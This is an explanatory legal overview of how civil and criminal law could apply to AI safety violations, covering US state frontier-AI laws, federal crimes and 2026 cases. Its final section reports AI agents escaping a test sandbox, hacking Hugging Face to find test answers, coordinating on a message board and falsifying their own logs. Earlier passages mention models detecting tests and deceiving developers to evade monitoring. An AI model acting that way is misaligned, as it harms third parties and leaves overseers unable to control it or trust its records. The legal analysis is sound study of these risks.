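# Parallel civil and criminal enforcement for serious AI safety violations

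## How civil and criminal enforcement differ, and why one event can lead to both

Parallel proceedings are civil, administrative and criminal investigations or cases about the same conduct, running at the same time or one after another. If a factory dumps waste into a river and then falsifies its monitoring records, a regulator may fine it, a lawsuit may force it to clean up, and its managers may go on trial. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) could face the same combination if it breaks a safety rule, hides an incident or causes serious harm.

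AI safety law is new, so most of the settled practice comes from older fields. US pollution law is a close model. It also relies on companies to monitor themselves and report problems, and most of its statutes provide for administrative, civil and criminal enforcement side by side.

### Three kinds of enforcement

Administrative enforcement takes place inside a government agency, without a court. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), a legal overview for members of Congress, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can itself order a company to correct a violation, withdraw some permits, and impose penalties. The legal maximum is mostly between $20,000 and $70,000 per violation. Some corrective orders need no hearing, but a penalty usually requires one, where both sides present evidence to an agency official. Most enforcement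 is administrative. In fiscal year 2024, EPA filed 987 complaints seeking administrative penalties, compared with 60 new civil complaints in court.

Civil judicial enforcement is a lawsuit. EPA cannot bring one itself, so it refers the matter to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to sue. A judge can then impose penalties above the administrative limits and issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. "Civil enforcement" is the broader term and covers both agency action and lawsuits, because in both a public authority seeks money, orders or compliance duties without a criminal conviction.

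Prosecutors bring criminal cases. For a federal felony, they normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is probable cause to bring a charge. According to EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement*, the possibility of prison most distinguishes criminal from civil law. A civil defendant can settle without admitting a violation, whereas a guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the crime.

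The table compares the three under federal pollution law.

| | Administrative action | Civil lawsuit | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The agency | The Department of Justice, on the agency's referral; under some statutes also private citizens | Federal prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Preponderance of the evidence | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
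| Mental state | Usually none; an accident is enough | Usually none; an accident is enough | Usually knowledge; for some offences negligence or willfulness |
| Tools for getting evidence | Inspections, interviews, sampling, mandatory records, written information requests | The same, plus the exchange of documents and sworn testimony before trial | Search warrants, arrests, grand jury subpoenas for documents and testimony |
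| Possible outcomes | Corrective orders, loss of a permit, limited penalties | Larger penalties, injunctions, settlements that a court can enforce | Fines, restitution to victims, probation, prison for individuals |

The difference in the mental state required matters at least as much as the difference in the standard of proof. Civil liability for pollution is generally strict, so a company that commits a violation is liable whatever it knew. A crime usually requires that someone acted knowingly, which in most cases means that they knew the facts, even if they didn't know the law. A manager who knows that a pipe is discharging gasoline generally cannot plead ignorance of the rules, but one who honestly believes the liquid is water has a defence. Some offences require willfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and a few require only negligence. Under the doctrine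 of willful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect a federal agency's power to impose penalties on its own. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of cases that common-law courts once heard, and securities fraud was similar enough to common-law fraud. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld a different arrangement by eight votes to one. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Federal Communications Commission may issue a penalty order without a jury because the order binds nobody until the Department of Justice wins a fresh jury trial.

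The law is still changing. In 2025 a federal appeals court allowed an agency to impose penalties itself for breaches of technical rules on packaging hazardous materials, because those rules did not derive from the common law. By the same reasoning, a federal AI regulator could probably impose its own fine on a developer that broke a technical testing rule. A penalty for deceiving the public about safety looks much more like the one in *Jarkesy*, and would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it followed a jury trial.

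### How a company commits a crime, and why its managers can face charges too

A company has no mind of its own, and early common-law writers concluded that it could not commit a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view for federal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that one Detroit dealer would in effect pay 18 cents, and the railroad refunded the difference after each shipment. Federal law forbade such rebates. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. The railroad was fined $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000.

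The railroad argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders and that no board of directors could lawfully authorise a crime. The Court rejected both arguments. In civil cases, employers already had to pay for wrongs that employees committed on the job, even against orders, and the justices saw criminal liability as "only a step farther". They also reasoned that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit.

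The rule has changed little since. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the government must show that an employee or other agent acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company need not have profited, and a policy against the conduct is not a defence. In a 1985 case, a laboratory company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had broken the law out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding trouble with its regulator.

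An employee's knowledge counts as the company's knowledge. When no single employee knew enough to be guilty, some courts combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company, while others doubt that this is sound law. The disagreement could matter a good deal for AI developers, because one employee may run a safety test, another approve a release and a third write to the regulator.

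Critics have long thought the federal rule too harsh on companies. Many states have a narrower rule, and the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* notes that in those states misconduct by junior employees may not be enough to make a company liable unless senior management was involved. Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, accepts that the federal rule covers too much conduct but argues that it also leaves out misconduct it should cover. In practice, prosecutors soften the rule by choosing which cases to bring. The Justice Department lists eleven factors for them to weigh, including how widespread the wrongdoing was, how good the company's compliance program was, and whether civil or regulatory remedies would be adequate. A strong civil case can therefore be a reason not to bring a criminal one.

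A company's guilt does not shield its managers from liability, as Pomeroy's case shows. Managers are liable for crimes they commit themselves, for those they order or knowingly assist, and for foreseeable crimes that fellow conspirators commit in furtherance of a common plan. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives can also be liable for violations they took no part in. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a food safety case, the Supreme Court allowed the conviction of an officer who had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The offence in *Park* required no guilty knowledge. Where a pollution statute does require it, a number of courts have insisted on proof that the officer knew or was willfully blind, and have refused to infer this from rank alone. It is unclear whether any court would treat an AI model as the kind of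 public danger that justifies the doctrine.

Justice Department policy is to consider individuals separately from the company because a company acts only through people, and charging them may deter more than action against the company. Under this policy, a settlement with the company should not protect anyone who works there from prosecution, except in extraordinary circumstances or under a few approved programs.

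### Why governments use both tracks

Civil action is fast. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA can order a company to stop a violation based on whatever information the agency has, before anyone has established who was to blame. A criminal case takes longer and can fail if prosecutors cannot prove a single element of the offense, but a conviction condemns deliberate wrongdoing as such, and prosecutors can charge individuals. A federal court observed in 2007 that the threat of prison gives company officers a stronger reason to report honestly than do fines, which a business may treat as a cost.

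The nature of a case often changes as evidence comes in. Justice Department guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service gives two situations that suit parallel proceedings. In one, a civil case turns up evidence of deliberate violations. In the other, a criminal investigation finds ongoing contamination that a court order should stop quickly. The Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* directs its lawyers to consider every available remedy from the day a case arrives. If prosecutors decide not to charge someone because intent is in doubt or the evidence is too weak, they should talk to their civil colleagues, who may still be able to act.

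One event can also lead to charges under several laws. After a fatal welding accident on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico in 2012, the government charged the owner, the operator and several contractors with offences under an offshore safety law and the Clean Water Act, and with involuntary manslaughter. Similarly, a company that falsifies a required discharge report to hide illegal dumping commits a crime under the Clean Water Act, with up to two years in prison for a first offence. The general criminal code may apply too, with maximum terms of five years for a false statement to the government and twenty for falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors often use these general laws, and 21 percent of Clean Air Act prosecutions between 1983 and 2019 included false-statement charges.

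Running civil and criminal enforcement in parallel raises three recurring worries. Prosecutors may exploit civil investigators' easier evidence-gathering powers to build a criminal case they could not fairly have built themselves. Several authorities may each punish a company in full for the same misconduct. And people who fear prosecution may keep quiet about what went wrong when a safety regulator most needs to hear it.

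### What counts as a serious AI safety violation

No single law defines a "serious AI safety violation". The term is most useful if it covers three types of conduct, which can overlap.

- Breaking a safety duty: failing to do what a law, an official order or another binding obligation requires, such as carrying out a test or reporting an incident on time.
- Deceiving the public or an authority about safety, whether by a false statement or by leaving out something that makes the rest misleading.
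- Causing grave harm, such as deaths or very large losses, or recklessly risking it.

Breach of duty is the natural ground for civil enforcement because it may not require proof of anyone's state of mind. Deception can support either track, and the documents themselves supply much of the evidence. Grave harm is probably the hardest of the three to prosecute, even though it sounds the most criminal. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, describes cases that show why. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the defect and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged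 the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

In a California case, by contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour, though the murder verdict led to further litigation. Knoller had received repeated warnings about the dogs, which had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control in about 30 incidents, but she kept walking them unmuzzled through an apartment building. In its guide, Just Security suggests that an AI developer might similarly face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to specific and imminent serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. General awareness that a model could be misused would probably not be enough. Just Security rates the present risk of such charges against developers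 as low, but expects the standard of reasonable precaution to rise as the dangers become better understood.

A hypothetical case brings the three types together. Company X is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as defined by the computing thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. In its published safety framework, which describes how it tests for and limits severe risks, the company promises a particular safeguard against misuse of its next model. An internal test before release shows that the safeguard fails, but Company X releases the model anyway. Some months later, a user gets past the safeguard and causes serious damage. Company X sends the authorities an incident report that leaves out the failed test.

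The broken promise may be a breach of duty, the report may be deceptive, and the release may have been reckless. A civil regulator could start from the documents alone, comparing the framework with the test result and the report. A prosecutor would have to find out what particular people knew. If the employee who wrote the report had never heard of the test, a regulator might still have a good case against Company X, but a prosecutor would probably have none against that employee. The prosecutor would need to show that someone else had deliberately kept the result out. If the employee knew of the test and omitted it on an executive's instructions, the employee, the executive and the company could all face charges.

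## Which laws a serious AI safety violation could break

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and these laws rely on civil penalties. The criminal laws that could also apply to Company X's conduct are older and more general. Under most of them, guilt depends on what a particular person knew or intended.

### The AI safety laws and their civil penalties

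California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the idea behind it is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

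A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

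Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be a law enforcement agency. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results.
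- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Many alarming events fall short of this. California said that an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho,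 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break it. This standard is close to negligence and much easier to prove than the mental state required for most crimes.

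SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and it covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they fail to do so. The act also does not explain how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a report with three misleading passages is one violation or three.

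SB 53 does not directly forbid the release of a dangerous model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the act for requiring little more than a disclosure of intentions, and notes that SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed, contained deployment prohibitions and mandatory audits. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the lighter approach because it lets lawmakers learn from real incidents before they write stricter rules. A reckless release therefore breaches SB 53 mainly when the developer breaks a commitment in its own framework, which makes a company with a vague framework harder to sue.

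In 2026 California added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's SB 53. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps most of SB 53's definitions but is stricter in several places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, which should make broken promises easier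 to identify. Developers must also report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. In California, a company could argue that it was still investigating and had not yet "discovered" the incident.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can itself impose a $1,000 penalty for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. *Jarkesy* does not bar these penalties, because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment's civil jury guarantee to the states.

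Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Where the California and New York laws differ, DLA Piper (2026) found that Illinois legislators usually chose the stronger version. They took California's whistleblower protections, which New York lacks, and New York's higher penalties for repeat violations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, incident reports go to both the state attorney general and the emergency management agency, so the official who can sue learns of the incident immediately. Large developers must also pay for an independent audit, and failing to have one is itself a violation.

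The EU AI Act places similar duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

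| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
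| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |

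Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois date for frameworks. In Europe, other parts of the AI Act carry different maximum fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for prohibited uses of AI. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are separate from those for general-purpose models.

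European fines can be much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent is $600 million, while the fine for a single violation in California is at most $1 million.

None of these penalties is criminal, but the three state laws leave room for prosecution because each provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A court or Congress could still override the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

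### False statements, altered records and obstruction

The obvious federal charge against someone who misleads an authority about AI safety is making a false statement, under section 1001 of the federal criminal code. The statement must be material, meaning it could influence an official decision, and the speaker must make it knowingly and willfully. The Justice Department accepts that "willfully" requires knowing that the lie was unlawful. Section 1001 also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but only if the person had a legal duty to reveal it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's concealment convictions because he had no such duty.

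Section 1001 applies only to matters within the jurisdiction of the federal government, and SB 53 reports go to a state office, so a lie to that office is not automatically a federal crime. This could change if California uses its power under SB 53 to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Section 1001 would probably apply to a developer that chose this option, because it would be reporting under federal requirements.

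State criminal law covers some false filings. In New York, knowingly filing a written document that contains a false statement with a public office is a misdemeanour, and it is a felony if the person also intends to defraud the state. California makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. Whether an incident report is an instrument in that sense would probably be disputed.

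Section 1519 covers anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper handling of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if no investigation has started. The self-driving car company Cruise faced this charge over a crash report that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Intent could be harder to prove in an AI case, because models increasingly write and manage the records of their own work. If an AI agent deletes the log of a failed safety test without being told to, no person intended to obstruct anything. But an engineer who notices the gap and tells a federal agency that the log is complete could be criminally liable for knowingly misleading the agency.

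Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a pending proceeding before a federal agency. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the law expressly includes withholding or concealing information.

The case of Joseph Sullivan shows how this can turn a civil inquiry into a criminal matter. Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civil regulator, was investigating the company's data security after a breach in 2014. He testified to the FTC in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had found another way in. They had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC, which then negotiated a settlement without knowing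 of the second breach. Uber's new management disclosed the breach in November 2017.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a federal felony and taking active steps to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) and upheld both convictions.

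An AI safety executive who hid an incident from a pending federal inquiry could face the same obstruction charge, even if nobody committed a crime in the incident itself. The second charge, misprision, would be harder to bring because it requires that somebody committed a felony. If a model broke into a computer without any person intending it, there may have been no felony to hide.

### Fraud on customers and investors

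Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud, and the maximum sentence is usually 20 years. A company that sold access to a model by advertising a safeguard it knew had failed would be an obvious candidate for prosecution. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not show that the defendant meant the victim to lose money. The defendants had won bridge-painting contracts by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged business as a supplier, and the fact that they had done the painting was no defense. By the same logic, a company that lied about a model's safety to sell access to it could be convicted even if its customers were satisfied with the model.

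Wire fraud requires deception aimed at obtaining money or property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed traffic lanes for political revenge and lied about the reason, because their scheme aimed to use regulatory power rather than obtain money or property. Obstruction laws would better fit a developer that lied only to stop a regulator from intervening.

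Intent to defraud could also be difficult to prove when a safety claim rests on the model's own behaviour. A model may behave well in a safety test because it detects that it is being tested. If the company honestly relied on that result, its public claim could be badly wrong without being fraudulent. Intent would be easier to prove if staff had told executives that the result was unreliable.

### Acts that no person intended

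The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also has offences for causing damage. One of these requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers while pursuing an ordinary task does what the act prohibits, but the crime also requires human intent. If an engineer told the agent to break in, the engineer is guilty, because federal law treats a person who willfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it. If no one told it to, prosecutors would need another way to connect the intrusion to a person's mental state.

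A court could treat the agent like an employee, in which case the company might be liable for the intrusion under the *New York Central* rule. A Just Security article predicts that this kind of liability will become increasingly likely as companies let AI systems make decisions. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given about bereavement fares. But *Moffatt* was a civil negligence case, and the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as the airline's agent.

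A serious weakness in the argument is that the *New York Central* rule transfers an employee's guilt to the employer, and a model has no legal guilt to transfer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. A court could depart from this view, but criminal courts are usually reluctant to extend an offence in ways defendants could not have foreseen.

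A stronger case would rely on what people knew before the event. The first time an agent breaks out of a test environment, its developer may be surprised. If the company sees this happen repeatedly and keeps running the agent with the same internet access, a prosecutor could more plausibly argue that someone consciously accepted the intrusions. Even then, knowing that something might happen is not the same as intending it, so the prosecutor might do better with an offence based on recklessness, such as manslaughter if someone died.

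### Crimes that users commit with a model

The developer may also be involved only indirectly, because a user commits the crime. To convict the developer of aiding that crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the developer took some active step to help and wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions to show how hard this is to prove.

In 2018, the Justice Department indicted seven people connected with Backpage, a classified advertising website, for facilitating prostitution. Staff had removed explicit language from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderation. The company also capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others.

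In 2014, prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, but the government dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Unlike Backpage, which had shaped its service around the illegal trade, FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

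Most AI developers look more like FedEx, because they sell a general-purpose tool and a criminal gets much the same product as anyone else. A developer would move closer to Backpage if it weakened a safeguard to keep customers it knew were criminals. The Justice Department has also signalled caution. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, told a digital-asset conference that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the law is technology neutral, so the same approach would presumably apply to AI.

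### Export controls

The same breach of export control law can lead to a civil or a criminal penalty, depending on whether it was willful. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty on a company that exports a controlled item without a licence, even by accident. The maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If the company acted willfully, prosecutors can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. The act also forbids misleading the Commerce Department about an export.

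Until recently, export control law mattered to AI companies mainly because of the chips they used. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

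An export-control order addressed to a particular company makes willfulness much easier to prove in a criminal case. A developer that released a model in defiance of such an order, or lied to get it lifted, could hardly claim that it did not know the rules. Export controls may therefore give prosecutors the most direct way to bring federal charges over a frontier AI developer's decisions, even though Congress did not design them as a safety law.

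A user abroad who sends questions to a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, so a defendant could still argue that this is not an export. Intent would again be an obstacle if an AI agent copied controlled weights to a foreign server without instructions. The developer might owe a civil penalty for the transfer, but a criminal case would need a person who knew of it and willfully let it happen.

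### Hiding a serious danger

Section 387 of the California Penal Code comes closest to making it a crime to stay silent about a safety problem. It applies to companies and to managers with responsibility for safety or product testing. If they have actual knowledge of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice, they must tell the state's workplace safety regulator in writing and warn affected employees within 15 days, or immediately if there is imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. They need not report a danger that they fix within the reporting period. A manager who knowingly fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years, and a company can be fined up to $1 million.

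The definition of a product includes intangible goods and services, so it could cover an AI model. A manager can have "actual knowledge" of a danger just by having information that would convince a reasonable person in the same position that it exists.

Two other elements are harder to satisfy. Normal or reasonably foreseeable use of the product must create a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and one failed safeguard would rarely be enough to show this. The danger must also fall under the authority of an agency listed in section 387, such as those for workplace safety, food and drugs, and consumer products. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, is not listed. A dangerous medical chatbot might fall under the drug regulator's authority, but a model that helps users build weapons probably would not fall under any listed agency's.

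### Arguments over new AI crimes

Existing criminal law punishes lies much more effectively than dangerous decisions. A developer that discloses a severe risk and then takes it anyway may commit no offence unless someone is hurt. Supporters of new criminal offences see this as a gap. They argue that waiting for a death is a poor policy if the first fatal incident may kill thousands, and that a civil penalty of $1 million is unlikely to deter a company worth hundreds of billions.

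Italy has gone furthest towards filling the gap. Its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes and increased the penalties for some crimes committed with AI. It also gave the government twelve months to draft new offences for failing to adopt safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security, but nobody has to be harmed, and negligence can be enough. The new rules are supposed to consider how much control the person really had over the system when assigning blame. These offences would address the problem of unintended acts by punishing the failure to take precautions rather than what the model later did.

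In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Defining a crime by what a model can do is also difficult because developers often learn the full extent of a model's abilities only after training it. A fair offence would have to depend on what the developers did once they knew.

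Federal policy has been moving away from new regulatory crimes. *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order President Trump signed on May 9, 2025, argues that there are too many regulatory offences for anyone to know them all. It discourages prosecution for breaches of regulations that require no guilty mind, and directs agencies to state the necessary mental state when they create an offence. The order does not prevent Congress or a state from creating an AI crime, and it exempts laws related to national security, which probably include most export controls. Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm caused, the defendant's expertise and whether the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. All three factors would weigh strongly in favour of referring a frontier developer that knowingly broke a safety rule.

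The fair notice objection is strongest against an offence of failing to take "reasonable" precautions, because experts still disagree about what those are for frontier models. Italy's approach will be difficult to apply for that reason. A narrow offence of knowingly deceiving an AI safety regulator is easier to justify. That duty is easy to understand, and the offence would close the gap that section 1001 leaves when a report goes to a state. SB 53's civil ban on misleading statements could still cover careless mistakes.

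### What Company X may have done wrong

Company X promised a safeguard, released its model after a test showed that the safeguard failed, and left the test out of its incident report. If Company X is a large frontier developer in California, releasing the model without the promised safeguard probably breached the company's own framework, which is one violation of SB 53.

The case over the incident report is less straightforward, because the report might be complete without the failed test. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It does not require the cause. The attorney general would do better to argue that leaving out the test made the report misleading about how Company X manages catastrophic risk. That argument would work even if the damage was too small to make a report compulsory,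 provided that the report dealt with catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty for two violations would be $2 million. In New York it could be $4 million from 2027, if a court counted the second as a later violation.

Whether prosecutors could charge federal crimes of dishonesty depends heavily on where Company X sent the report. If it went only to California, section 1001 would be hard to use. If it also went to a federal agency with authority over the matter, the person who removed the test result could face charges under sections 1001 and 1519. Section 1505 would apply only if a federal proceeding was already pending, as one was in Sullivan's case.

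Wire fraud may be the strongest federal charge that does not depend on the report. Prosecutors would look for customers who paid for the model because of the promised safeguard, and for executives who kept selling it on that basis after seeing the test. The user who caused the damage may be guilty of computer intrusion or another crime, but Company X would share that guilt only if it had meant to help the user commit it. An export charge would require a licence condition or an order covering the model. Section 387 would require a substantial probability of death or serious harm and a suitable regulator, and neither is evident from the facts so far.

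Almost all of these charges depend on the same evidence: the test result, the list of people who received it, the messages in which they decided to release the model, and the earlier drafts of the incident report.

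## How authorities responded to two OpenAI cases in 2026

In 2026, authorities investigated OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over two sets of events. In July its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Several states and members of Congress began inquiries, and California sued. Florida had already opened civil and criminal investigations into harm ChatGPT allegedly did to the public. Both states' lawsuits are at an early stage, so most of what the attorneys general say about OpenAI is still unproven.

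### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. It did not yet know which model the agents used. A group of state attorneys general later recounted that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI.

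Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the models behind the breach were its own: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was measuring how well the models could hack and had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Nobody had told them to attack another company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement about the incident.

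OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, the groups found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

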